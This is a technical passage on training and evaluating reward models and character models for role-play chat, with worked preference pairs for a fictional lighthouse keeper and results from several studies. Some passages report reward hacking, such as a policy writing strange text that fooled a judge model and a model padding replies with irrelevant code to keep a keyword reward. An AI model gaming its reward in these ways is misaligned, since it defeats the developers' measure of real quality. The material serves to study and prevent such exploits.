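A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts which reply was chosen, so a reward model can pick correctly without modeling the character. Suppose the chosen reply is longer in 80% of pairs. A reward model that only counted words would then be 80% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy of Meta's last reported reward model on static preferences. Training against it would make replies longer and change little else.

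A reward model can also use the source of a reply as a shortcut. Fang and colleagues built their larger dataset by having six language models, ranging from a small Qwen model to GPT-4o, answer each context. If the stronger models usually win, the reward model can learn to recognize phrases those models use often. The problem is worse when a novelist wrote the chosen reply and a language model wrote the rejected one, because the two differ in every sentence. Ding and colleagues' rephrasing of human lines reduces this difference, but it could weaken a voice as distinctive as Ilse's. Where possible, it is safer to have the same writer or model produce both replies.

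Meta filters its preference pairs by how much the two replies differ in length and number of emojis. This removes the pairs with the largest differences, but not small differences that are consistent across pairs. If the chosen reply is three words longer in every pair, each pair may pass the filter and the model can still learn to write longer replies. Meta therefore also tracks how often features such as emojis, formatting or the phrase "I feel like" appear across all chosen replies and across all rejected ones. It repeats these measurements on the model's own replies after each stage of training.

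Instructions to judges can keep some shortcuts out of the data. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) uses a rubric under which the judge should not automatically prefer longer or more emotional replies, because a brief or neutral one may suit the character better. The judge also shouldn't reward eloquence that doesn't reflect the character's personality. This is good advice for anyone judging Ilse, although judges may not follow it.

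Changing the training loss can also help with length. Ordinary DPO adds up the changes in log-probability over all the tokens in a reply. If training makes every token 10% more likely, the total rises by 2.9 for a 30-token reply and 0.6 for a 6-token reply, so the longer reply affects the loss much more. Meng and Chen divide each total by the number of tokens, so both replies gain about 0.1. But the model can still learn to favor longer replies if the chosen replies in the data are nearly always longer.

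The conversations used as training prompts need cleaning even when the chosen and rejected replies are clean, because a character model also copies the conversation it is continuing. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that their reward model scored, so that emojis could not raise the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that the policy was copying emojis from earlier turns and amplifying the habit, so they began cleaning the prompts too.

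A simple test can expose many of these problems before training. A model is shown only the two replies, without the profile or conversation, and asked to guess which one was chosen. If it guesses correctly much more than half the time, the pairs contain a shortcut. Some of the differences it finds may be legitimate, since an incoherent reply is bad for any character, but a high score is a bad sign for pairs meant to teach fidelity.

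### One context, four faults

Suppose a visitor asks Ilse whether she thought of leaving during the winter the supply boat never came. The table gives one chosen reply and four rejected ones, each with a different fault.

| Reply | Text | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | "Thought about it. Then the lamp needed trimming, and after that the ice came in. By spring I'd forgotten what I was going to leave for." | None |
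| Rejected: tender | "I did think about it. Then my dear old lamp needed trimming, and soon the lovely ice arrived. By spring I was so glad I had stayed." | Wrong voice |
| Rejected: false memory | "Thought about it. Then the boat brought oil, and after that the ice came in. By spring I'd forgotten what I was going to leave for." | Contradicts her history |
| Rejected: evasive | "Fog tonight. The lamp needs trimming, and after that I'll see to the lens. By morning the wind will have gone round to the north." | Ignores the question |
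| Rejected: cliffhanger | "Thought about it. Then the lamp needed trimming, and after that the ice came in. What I found in it I'll tell you tomorrow." | Plays games with the visitor |

All five replies have three sentences and 24 to 27 words, with no emojis, exclamation marks or stage directions. A model can't pick out the chosen reply by its length, or by learning only that Ilse is gruff. The reply with the false memory is in her voice throughout, and its only error is including a boat that never arrived. The evasive reply sounds even more like her than the chosen one does.

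The cliffhanger is the hardest reply to judge. An annotator whose guide favors replies that keep the conversation going could easily prefer it, and a user might too. It is rejected only because the profile describes someone blunt. The same approach can produce pairs for goodbyes, with a plain farewell chosen and a plea to stay rejected.

These pairs still contain a shortcut, because the tender reply is always rejected. The remedy is to write a second profile, for a sentimental keeper who adores her rock, and reverse the labels so that the tender reply is chosen and Ilse's own reply is rejected. Tenderness alone then no longer predicts which reply is chosen, so the model has to use the profile. This takes almost no extra work, since the replies already exist.

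Pairs with a single fault are rather artificial, however. A real character model's replies are more likely to be tender, forgetful and evasive at once, so these pairs work best as a supplement to ranked samples of those replies. Writing several good answers for each context also helps, because otherwise the model trains on one sentence about spring four times and may start to repeat it verbatim.

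### When the gap widens but the good reply fades

DPO's loss can fall even as both the chosen and rejected replies become less likely, and closely matched pairs expose this weakness. The same network produces both replies, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of similar ones, and the reply with the false memory shares most of its words with the chosen reply. This risk probably grows as a team removes more shortcuts from its pairs.

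In the earlier example, the combined probability of replies A and B fell from 10% to 1.4%. The other 8.6 percentage points went to replies that no one had judged and that may be worse than B.

*ACTOR* therefore adds a second term to the loss, in a combination known as regularized preference optimization, or RPO:

L_RPO = L_DPO − α · (1/|y_c|) · Σ_t log π(y_c,t | x, y_c,<t)

The added term is the SFT loss on the chosen reply, averaged over its |y_c| tokens and weighted by α. This loss falls only when the chosen reply itself becomes more likely.

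In each of two possible results of training, with β at 0.1, α at 1 and a reply A that is 20 tokens long, A goes from one-ninth as likely as B to five-ninths as likely.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | DPO loss | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 9% | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Both replies fade | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| A becomes likelier | 2% | 3.6% | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

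Plain DPO gives the two results the same loss. With the added term, the result in which Ilse is more likely to give reply A has the lower total. But the total also falls when both replies become less likely, from 0.92 to 0.88, so the term discourages this outcome but doesn't prevent it. A larger α would discourage it more strongly, but would also make training more like plain imitation.

*ACTOR* uses an α of 1 for the Qwen models and 0.25 for Llama. Its ablations remove parts of the context, not the added term, so they don't show how much the term helps. Even with the term, the 14B model's fidelity in open-ended scenes fell. Anyone training on such pairs should track the probability of the chosen replies as well as the gap between chosen and rejected ones, and read what the model writes in open-ended scenes.

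## Training a reward model for role-play

A developer could score role-play with one of the many reward models that other groups have released. Most of those models were trained on comparisons of assistants' answers, where a warm and forthcoming reply is often preferred. They may therefore score Ilse's chatty reply B above her gruff reply A.

RoleRMBench measures how common such mistakes are. Each test item has a profile, a conversation and two candidate final replies, one of which human annotators judged better. A reward model is correct if it scores that reply higher, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Ding and colleagues tested 16 open general-purpose reward models, several large chatbots acting as judges, an earlier role-play reward model called CharacterRM, and their own RoleRM.

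| Model | Average of seven capabilities | Role consistency | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward (best general model) | 70.58% | 67.61% | 75.00% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 69.12% | 66.90% | 67.65% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 67.55% | 66.20% | 62.50% |
| CharacterRM | 61.11% | 56.34% | 55.88% |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B (worst general model) | 47.17% | 39.44% | 45.59% |
| RoleRM | 88.32% | 80.28% | 88.24% |

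RoleRM beat the best general model by almost 18 points (the paper's "over 24%" is a relative gain). The 16 general models averaged 57% on role consistency, slightly below their 60% on storytelling, which Ding and colleagues single out as their weakest area. They averaged 66% on safety. A team that trained Ilse against a typical general model would get judgments only slightly better than chance on role consistency, the quality it cared about most.

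The benchmark is small, with about 430 pairs in all and 50 to 71 per capability, judging by its reported percentages. The margin of error is therefore roughly four points on each average and ten or more on most single capabilities. RoleRM's lead is far too large to be due to chance, but the best few general models are indistinguishable, and the two that scored 47% may be no better than chance.

RoleRM's result may still be partly due to the test's similarity to its training data. The same researchers built the model and the test, drew on the same four role-play datasets for both, and judged both by the same seven criteria, although no pair appears in both. The better replies in the test also began as human-written lines, as some of those in RoleRM's training pairs probably did, so RoleRM may have learned to recognize such lines even after rephrasing. Each dialogue has only one good and one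 bad reply, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can rank several decent replies, as GRPO requires.

### What RoleRM learned from

RoleRM is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, so its advantage comes from its data. After filtering, the human rankings described earlier supplied about 205,000 pairs. Ding and colleagues added 50,000 samples from existing role-play datasets and 106,500 general preference pairs. They used only 6,500 pairs from HelpSteer2, one of the general datasets, because they required the same reply to win on all five rated qualities, such as correctness and coherence.

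Retraining on this mixture improved all seven capabilities. Ding and colleagues conclude that careful, consistent labels matter more than whether the data concern subjective tasks. Their evidence is weak because they added general and role-play data together. The largest general set, 80,000 pairs from the company Skywork, evidently helps little by itself, since Skywork's own Llama-based model of the same size and version scored only 52% on RoleRMBench. General pairs probably improve the coherence and instruction following that role-play also needs, but a model can't learn from them that a character, such as a lighthouse keeper, may ignore a greeting.

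### A margin that depends on the pair

Fang and colleagues changed the loss as well as the data. Their method, ChARM, uses the fact that a reward model is still a language model and can estimate how likely it would be to write each reply itself. It computes the SFT loss on both replies, which measures how surprising each one is, and takes the difference:

M = L_SFT(rejected) − L_SFT(chosen)

M is positive when the chosen reply is the less surprising one. Fang and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model understands the role and that the label is probably right. They then subtract M from the gap between the two scores:

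loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − M)

The last column below shows 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − M), which is how strongly the pair pushes the two scores apart when the model already scores the chosen reply one point higher.

| M | Which reply is less surprising | Loss | Push on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Chosen | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 0 | Neither | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| −0.5 | Rejected | 0.20 | 0.18 |

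A pair with a confident label has about 40% more influence on training than under the ordinary loss, and the reward model has to score its two replies further apart. A pair with a doubtful label has about a third less influence than under the ordinary loss, so it does less damage if the label is wrong.

A surprising reply can still be a good one. Fang and colleagues derive M from the KL divergence between the model and the writers of the two replies. That divergence includes a term for how unpredictable each writer is, which they drop because it doesn't depend on the model. But a writer with an unusual style is hard to predict even for a model that has learned the style perfectly. Reply B will also be much easier to predict than reply A for a model with an assistant's habits. M is then negative, and the training gives less weight to the pair that could correct those habits.

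Implementations should average the SFT loss over tokens. The printed formula sums it, so if each token has a loss of 2.5 and the chosen reply is four tokens longer than the rejected one, M is −10, which outweighs a score gap of 1. It also seems wise to hold M fixed during each update. Otherwise the model can reduce its loss by getting better at writing rejected replies and worse at writing chosen ones, which lowers M. ChARM adds an SFT term, weighted at 0.01, to preserve the model's ability to role-play. Without it, accuracy fell by 3.6 points on consistency and 4.9 on attractiveness.

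Fang and colleagues trained separate 7-billion-parameter models for those two qualities. They compared the models with human choices on 1,000 pairs with characters from the training data and 1,000 pairs with new characters.

| Method | Consistency, familiar characters | Consistency, new characters | Attractiveness, familiar characters | Attractiveness, new characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 62.2% | 50.8% | 58.2% | 52.0% |
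| With margin and SFT term | 73.8% | 63.4% | 73.6% | 59.2% |
| With self-training as well | 74.4% | 64.4% | 73.8% | 62.6% |

The full method gained about 13 points on average, and nearly all of the gain came from the margin and its SFT term. It was still 10 to 11 points less accurate on new characters, which is a serious limitation for an app whose users invent characters every day.

The baseline was also very weak, scoring barely above chance on new characters. When the researchers trained on Skywork's 80,000 general pairs instead, the margin raised the score on RewardBench, a general test, from 87.4% to 90.5%. It raised the score on JudgeBench, which is harder, from 66.8% to 68.1%. The margin probably helps most when a team has only a few thousand noisy labels, as Fang and colleagues had for role-play.

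### Letting the reward model extend its own data

ChARM's self-training starts with a seed model trained on the expert labels. The model scores a pool of 20,000 pairs that no expert has labeled but in which one reply is presumed better. For each pair, the method adds the score gap G to the margin M:

Q = G + M

Pairs with Q above an upper threshold are added to the training set unchanged. If Q is below a lower threshold, the rejected reply is first rewritten in one of the ways described earlier. Pairs in between are held until the next round, when the retrained model scores them again.

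The self-training loop can save a good deal of labeling. Four rounds starting from 2,250 expert labels for each quality gave slightly better average accuracy than 4,800 labels without self-training. In the run that started from 4,800 labels, the later decline in average accuracy came entirely from attractiveness, where accuracy rose from 59.2% to 62.6% and then fell to 58.8%. Accuracy on consistency ended 0.4 points above where it began.

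A loop like this can also reinforce the seed model's mistakes. If the seed model wrongly favors stage directions, many of the pairs it accepts with most confidence will be ones in which stage directions win. A team can detect this with human-labeled pairs kept out of the loop. It should measure accuracy on those pairs separately for each quality and stop the loop when accuracy on either one starts to fall.

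### Scoring replies alone or side by side

ChARM and RoleRM are pointwise models. Nie and colleagues at Meta train both a pointwise and a pairwise model, starting each from Llama 3.1 70B. The pairwise model outputs a single number s for a pair of replies, where σ(s) is the probability that the first is better. They put the better reply first or second at random, so the pairwise model can't learn to favor a position.

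A pairwise model compares two replies directly, which should make small differences easier to detect, such as a supply boat that arrives in only one version of Ilse's winter. The pairwise model was slightly more accurate in most of Meta's tests of annotator agreement. But reinforcement learning needs a score for every reply. For a group of eight replies, a pointwise model produces eight scores, while a pairwise model needs 28 comparisons and may rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

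Meta uses the pointwise model to guide reinforcement learning and both models to compare the finished character model with its predecessor. The character model has never trained against the pairwise model, so an improvement that appears only in the pointwise scores may not be real. This check is useful but limited, because both reward models learned from the same annotators' choices. If those annotators favored flattery, both models probably score it highly.

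People also sometimes compare pointwise scores across conversations, although training doesn't make those scores comparable. Meta once selected difficult prompts by taking those with the lowest average scores. Long conversations scored lower regardless of quality, so the selection contained four times too many role-play and romance prompts. Nie and colleagues switched to prompts where the scores of several replies varied widely, which only requires comparing scores within one context.

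### Preferences that change between batches

Meta collected new preference pairs roughly every month and retrained its reward model on all the pairs collected so far. The table shows the pointwise model's accuracy on four of these batches from 2024, with static judgments first and live-chat judgments second.

| Training data up to | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
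|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 / 60.8% | 57.2 / 50.3% | 55.8 / 50.0% | 57.5 / 51.3% |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4% | 72.1 / 64.4% | 55.7 / 51.0% | 55.5 / 52.1% |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5% | 74.3 / 62.4% | 72.5 / 62.8% | 61.9 / 54.6% |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4% | 73.5 / 63.1% | 75.4 / 64.8% | 74.2 / 66.9% |

Every model did much worse on the batches that came after its training data. The November model got 61.9% of December's static pairs right and 54.6% of the live ones. Retraining with December's data raised these figures to 74.2% and 66.9%, with little or no loss on older batches.

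The September model's accuracy dropped in October and then stayed about the same through December, so preferences don't seem to have shifted gradually. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch reflects fairly distinct preferences, even though they kept the annotation guidelines nearly constant.

The replies may have changed more than the annotators did. Newer batches probably contain replies from newer character models, which Meta had trained against earlier reward models. Both replies in a pair would then have the qualities that the old reward model scores highly, so annotators would choose between them based on differences it never learned. Another possibility is that one source of replies usually won within a batch, and the reward model learned to recognize that source. Asking annotators to judge some September pairs again in December would help identify the cause. If they still agreed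 with the old labels, a change in taste could not be the main cause.

Testing a reward model on held-out pairs from the same batches as its training data overstates how accurate it will be on later ones. The December model's overall accuracy of 74.6% on static pairs comes from batches it had trained on. On the first batch after their training data, the three earlier models scored only 56% to 62% on static pairs and 50% to 55% in live chat. These lower figures better indicate how a reward model will perform once the character model has changed.

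A team can decide when to retrain its reward model by labeling a few hundred pairs of responses from its current character model and checking how often the reward model agrees with the labels. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about five points, so a drop in agreement from 74% to 62% would be obvious. Retraining makes sense after such a drop and before any large new round of reinforcement learning.

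### Rubrics and written reasoning

A single score doesn't tell a developer what is wrong with a reply. Several projects from 2026 therefore build the reward from written criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which each criterion k has a weight w_k and the reply earns a score s_k on it:

r = Σ_k w_k · s_k

Suppose the rubric for Ilse gives 3 points for her blunt voice, 2 for respecting her history and 1 for answering the visitor. Reply A gets full marks for voice and history and half for answering, so it scores 5.5. Reply B gets no points for voice and full marks for the other two, so it scores 3. If we swap the weights for voice and answering, A scores 4.5 and B scores 5. The rubric shows the trade-off, but someone still has to choose the weights.

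*ArcANE* uses a different rubric for each phase of a character's story, because the right behavior can change between phases. Scrooge, for example, should not be generous in the first chapter. Using these rubrics as the reward in GRPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's overall score from 60.2 to 68.2, as scored by a judge model not used in training. However, the model did not consistently get better at showing how a character changes between phases. Each reward covered a single phase, so the training did not score that change.

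Fixed rubrics are hard to write for millions of user-made characters. In *HER*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) list reliable rewards that match human preferences among the main things role-play training lacks. Their reward model, HER-RM, chooses new criteria for each conversation. According to AlphaNeural's *HER RM 32B*, a copy of the model card, the model reads the profile and dialogue, then writes three to five principles that distinguish the two replies. It first checks for flaws, such as a contradiction or an out-of-character line, and a violation can decide the comparison immediately. Otherwise, it compares the replies on each principle, weighs the results and picks a winner or declares a tie. The model was trained on more than 300,000 pairs and 107 principles.

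For Ilse, HER-RM could reject reply B as out of character before assessing how pleasant it is. That order works well for judging fidelity to a character. Developers can also check the written analysis, although it may not give the real reason for the verdict. The main drawback is that the method is slow, because the model writes a short analysis for every comparison.

*MemRole* (2026), which presents a competing method, provides some outside evidence for the approach. In its human evaluation, HER's character model won 65.6% of its comparisons, while CoSER-70B, a larger role-play model, won 42.1%. But HER also trains its character model to reason about the character's thoughts, so the result can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

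Reasoning doesn't make a judge hard to fool, either. *Echo-N1* (2025) used an off-the-shelf language model to reward replies that sounded human. The reward kept rising while the policy wrote increasingly strange text that fooled the judge. The researchers then trained their own judge, which reasons about a reply before labeling it human or machine. *VeriRole* tries to make the reward harder to exploit by first extracting definite cues from the context and basing the reward on them. This could catch an error such as Ilse praising the coffee from a boat that never came, but it would do little to measure whether she sounds like herself.

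### One score or several

RoleRM combines everything into one score, while Fang and colleagues score consistency and attractiveness separately. Separate scores are more work, but they let a team see when a gain in attractiveness makes the character less consistent. A single score hides that trade-off, which is set by whatever the annotators favored, and changing it later means collecting new labels.

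Separate scores need a common scale before they are added. If attractiveness ranges over ten points and fidelity over one, attractiveness will dominate the total even with equal weights. *Character-R1* rescales each type of reward separately for different categories of character, because the distributions differ between characters. An alternative is to reject replies below a minimum fidelity score and rank the rest by how enjoyable they are. This seems the safer choice for a character like Ilse, since a reply she would never give is then rejected however charming it is.

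### Choosing a test

The most trustworthy test for a companion app would use reply pairs collected from the current character model after the training data, with characters the reward model has never seen and labels on which several annotators agree. RoleRMBench is a useful outside check for reward models other than RoleRM, which comes from the same team. An established test can be worse than a small new one. CharacterRM, the reward model from the popular Chinese benchmark CharacterEval, picked the better reply only 61% of the time on RoleRMBench. Researchers still use it to score role-play, for example in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026).

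Even a good accuracy score is only indirect evidence that a reward model will be useful for training. *CE-RM* (2026) notes that reward models with impressive benchmark results have often been disappointing in reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues' self-training made their reward models one to two points more accurate, but the 7-billion-parameter character model trained on the improved rewards still scored 3.58 out of 5 on CharacterEval and rose only from 3.87 to 3.91 on the Chinese half of their own benchmark.

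## Optimizing the character model against the reward

A reward model scores replies, but a developer has to decide how to use the scores. An app can sample several replies and send the highest-scoring one, which leaves the character model unchanged. Reinforcement learning can change the model so much that it rarely writes anything but the kind of reply that scores highest. The table lists five methods, in increasing order of how much they change the model.

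| Method | Steps | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | For every message, sample N replies, score them and send the best | N times the writing, plus scoring, for as long as the app runs | Cannot send a reply that the model never writes |
| Rejection sampling | Sample replies to stored contexts, keep the high scorers and fine-tune on them | Sampling and scoring once per training round | Copies any habit that the winning replies share |
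| DPO | Train on a fixed set of preference pairs | No sampling or scoring once the pairs exist | The pairs show old mistakes, and good replies can become less likely |
| Online DPO | Sample replies from the current model, pair a better one with a worse one, update and repeat | Sampling and scoring throughout training | Exploits errors in the reward model |
| GRPO | Sample a group from the current model, use every score, update and repeat | Same as online DPO | Exploits errors in the reward model, and replies become alike |

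### How far best-of-N moves the model

Best-of-N is a sensible place to start because a team can switch it off at any time. Chai chose its app's replies this way. Suppose Ilse's model writes nine chatty replies for every gruff one, and the reward model always scores gruff replies higher. A single sample is gruff 10% of the time. Best-of-N returns a gruff reply whenever at least one of the samples is gruff, which happens 34% of the time with four samples and 81% with 16.

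KL divergence, the measure of drift used in the training penalty, also applies here. For best-of-N it has a simple upper limit:

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16 (a nat is the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). The derivation assigns each reply a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its score. A single sample is equally likely to fall at any percentile, but the best of N has density N·u^(N−1). The KL is the average of that density's logarithm, log N + (N − 1) log u, over best-of-N replies. For these replies, log u averages −1/N, which gives the formula. Ties between replies make the true figure lower.

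Best-of-N can make a reply at most N times as likely as before, and doubling N doubles the sampling compute but adds less than 0.7 nats of KL divergence from the original model. Training has no such limit, and with a β of 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a reply's odds relative to another reply by about 22,000. Best-of-N is much safer when the reward model is faulty, but it can't do much for a character model that is badly wrong. If Ilse's model writes a gruff reply once in a thousand attempts, a set of 16 samples will include one less than 2% of the time.

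Rejection sampling generates and scores extra replies in each training round rather than for every message. For each context, Nie and colleagues pick the most suitable of several models, sample replies from it, and keep the highest-scoring one if it passes a preset threshold. The candidate models include some with 405 billion parameters, although Meta deploys only 70-billion-parameter ones, so the deployed model can learn from replies it might never have written. Meta's reward model scores long conversations lower, so a single threshold would discard many replies from the conversations where a character has the most time to drift from its persona.

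### Meta's recipe

Meta combines three of these methods. It starts with SFT on rejection samples from internal chats and recent user traffic, mixed with safety data, examples of known failures and general training data from Llama 3.1. It then runs a small round of DPO, which Nie and colleagues treat as a patch for urgent safety and style problems, followed by online reinforcement learning focused on engagement.

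In this last stage, each prompt is a fixed piece of conversation, and the model learns to write only the next reply. This avoids simulating a user, but the earlier turns come from whichever model was live at the time. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and one on prompts from earlier versions, and compared them in a randomized A/B test. They measured engagement breadth, which is how regularly the average user was active during the test week, and depth, which is how much the active users did. Training on the recent prompts gave 10.6% higher depth and 1.6% higher breadth.

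Nie and colleagues conclude that training works best on contexts close to those the current model produces. Recent conversations probably also feature more of the characters and topics that were popular during the test, which could explain some of the gain. Either explanation is a reason to use fresh prompts.

A second test compared GRPO with online DPO, using the same starting model and data. Breadth was 1.52% higher with GRPO, perhaps because it uses the scores of all the sampled replies. The researchers give no margin of error for either test and no depth figure for this one, so GRPO's advantage is much less certain than "1.52%" suggests.

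Meta's preference for prompts whose replies vary widely in score also suits GRPO, which learns little except noise when the replies in a group are nearly equal. However, a wide spread can mean that the reward model is erratic on that prompt. Meta reports no A/B result for this choice, so it seems wise to read some of the selected replies before training on them.

Meta's drift penalty is looser than the standard one because its reference model is a moving average of the initial and later checkpoints rather than a frozen copy of the initial model. The reference gradually follows the policy, so the penalty restrains sudden changes more than slow ones.

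### What happened to other skills

Training for social chat made Meta's model worse at some other tasks. Version 7, the last before the public launch, scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, while the Llama model it came from scored 68.0%. On MBPP, which tests short Python programs, it scored 66.6% against 86.0%. Scores on six other benchmarks were roughly 2 to 7 points lower. These losses occurred even though Meta had included Llama's general training data to limit them. The figures reflect all of the training after Llama, so they don't show how much of the loss came from reinforcement learning. They do suggest that a company's character model may not also work well as its general assistant.

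The characters got better at following their descriptions. Violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8% in adversarial chats, and from about 27% to 16% on a broader test set over all fifteen versions. Nie and colleagues conclude that engagement and instruction following need not conflict. However, Meta's annotators had also corrected violations directly, so the result shows that a team can improve both qualities by working on both, but not that training for engagement alone preserves fidelity.

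### Rewards that a program can check

A policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes, so some researchers instead reward replies for facts that a program can check. *RAIDEN-R1* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses questions with definite answers in the character profile or earlier in the conversation. A language model extracts a keyword from each answer, and a reply earns 1 if it contains the keyword and 0 if it doesn't. When a user asks which city in Fujian the character comes from, for example, the keyword is Fuzhou. If an answer has several valid wordings, a small program accepts any of them, including the city's nicknames.

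The researchers used these rewards to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and compared it with the same model after SFT on the same data.

| Test | Before training | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the profile | 86.59% | 77.17% | 88.04% |
| Memory of the conversation | 80.25% | 86.92% | 88.65% |
| Limits of the character's knowledge | 62.77% | 42.68% | 51.44% |
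| Moving the topic forward | 37.31% | 7.46% | 35.82% |

GRPO did far less damage than SFT, probably because the model only had to get the key fact right and could otherwise keep its own writing style. But its score on the limits of the character's knowledge still fell by 11 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the untrained skills as comparable. Every keyword question has an answer, so training never rewarded the model for having a character admit to not knowing something.

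The reward also doesn't measure how the character sounds. If a user asked Ilse how long she has kept the light, "Thirty-one years" and "Thirty-one wonderful years, and even better now you're here!" would both earn a reward of 1. Wang and colleagues found that the model could add irrelevant text, such as computer code, without losing the reward, so they required more than 70% of the reply to be in Chinese characters and added a check on special tokens.

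*Character-R1* applies checkable rewards to the model's reasoning as well. Before replying, the model names which of ten aspects of the character, such as worldview or emotion, matters most at that moment, and it earns a reward if its choice matches a reference label. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this method on 650 examples raised its average on CharacterBench, a role-play benchmark scored out of 5, from 3.73 to 3.83, while SFT lowered it to 3.59. The training examples came from the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

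### Reasoning in character

Models that reason before answering don't automatically play characters better. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) proposed that they reason from the character's point of view, so that a model playing a historical figure, for example, would think with the knowledge and biases of that figure's time. It also suggested teaching this with reinforcement learning on role-play rewards.

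Xu and colleagues used a reasoning format that follows this approach. The model reasons first about what the other person wants, then about how the character would feel about it, and finally about what the character would do, even if it is unwise. During training, GRPO reinforced generic phrases in high-scoring replies as much as phrases specific to the character. The model's entropy, which measures its uncertainty about the next token, also fell steadily towards zero, so its replies to a given context became increasingly similar.

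Their alternative, RAPO, runs the model on each reply with and without the character profile and compares its entropy at every token. Tokens where the profile clearly changes the entropy count up to 20% more in good replies and up to 10% less in bad ones. For example, if the profile makes the model more certain that Ilse will mention the gulls, the word "gulls" gets extra credit when the reply scores well.

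The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss important changes. Suppose the model gives "wonderful" a 90% probability without Ilse's profile and gives "Fog" a 90% probability with it. Its uncertainty may be the same in both cases, so RAPO would give "Fog" no extra weight even though the profile has completely changed the reply. Running the model twice also slows training.

The table shows character fidelity on CoSER, a benchmark built from novels. According to *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), CoSER's judges are language models that look for specific flaws and rate how severe they are.

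| Model | Before training | Reasoning + GRPO | Reasoning + RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 34.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.7 | 34.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 35.1 | 34.0 |

RAPO avoided the loss of fidelity on both Qwen models, but GRPO did slightly better on Llama. Imitation also remains competitive. A version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on CoSER's training data scored 45.2, well above any model in the table. However, it did worse than the untrained model on CharacterBench, so much of its advantage probably came from training on material similar to the test.

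*CRPO* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of GRPO, which compares replies only within a group and so reinforces the best one even when they all sound like a generic assistant. The paper's method instead compares each reply's style score with a running average for that character, so every reply in a group can count as poor.

They also add to each group a reply written without the character profile. Suppose four gruff replies from Ilse all score 4. Ordinary GRPO gives no training signal here because every score equals the average. Adding a generic reply that scores 1 lowers the average to 3.4, so GRPO reinforces all four gruff replies.

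On CharacterBench, ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average from 3.70 to 3.83, and Tang and colleagues' method raised it to 4.04. PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm that usually trains a second network to predict future reward, reached 3.90. GRPO lowered the score for consistency with the character's attributes from 4.56 to 4.19, while Tang and colleagues' method raised it to 4.99. Their method's engagement score fell slightly, from 3.27 to 3.13, another sign that a model can become more faithful to its character while becoming less engaging. Again, the 650 training examples came from the benchmark.

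### Drift over a whole conversation

All of these methods score one reply at a time. If a user is kind to Ilse, she might soften a little with every reply. Each reply fits the one before it, so none would score badly, but by the twentieth she is asking about the user's lovely day. Training on fixed conversation histories doesn't account for how the model's own replies affect the rest of the conversation. Meta's use of recent traffic helps somewhat, because those histories contain replies from a similar model.

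Drift can begin early in a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a proposed cause, which is that the model pays less attention to its original instructions as the conversation grows. *SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking the model the same questions about its persona before the conversation and again later, then calculating how much the meaning of its answers has changed. For Ilse, a good question would be whether she enjoys having visitors.

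In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models on whole conversations to simulate a chat partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient in therapy. Without this training, models often played patients who recovered from depression after a few kind words, much as Ilse warms to every visitor.

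The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model talk to a second model and used a 70-billion-parameter model to judge whether each of the Llama model's lines fitted the persona. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model with PPO, which can account for how a line affects later rewards. They compared PPO with SFT and with KTO, which learns from single lines labeled good or bad. The table shows the share of lines that the judge considered consistent.

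| Role | Before training | SFT | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 61.9% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| Student | 82.4% | 82.6% | 58.5% | 99.4% |
| Patient | 65.7% | 56.1% | 33.9% | 90.4% |

For open-ended chat, the role closest to a companion app, SFT did as well as PPO and took about half an hour on two high-end GPUs, while PPO took about ten hours on at least three. PPO was clearly better for the student and the patient, whose partners gave them reasons to change. It slowed the patient's drift but did not stop it. After PPO training, the patient's consistency fell from 95.3% in 10-line conversations to 87.7% in 60-line ones, compared with a fall from 73.8% to 57.1% before training.

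The judge's mistakes may have affected these results, since the researchers used judge models for both training and testing. In one published example, a patient with severe imposter syndrome says he feels "like one wrong move and everything will come crashing down". The judge marked this as inconsistent with his persona, although it is a natural thing for him to say. A model trained on such judgments could learn to repeat its profile in every line. Human ratings supported the improvement, but Abdulhai and colleagues had people rate only ten dialogues from the trained models for each role.

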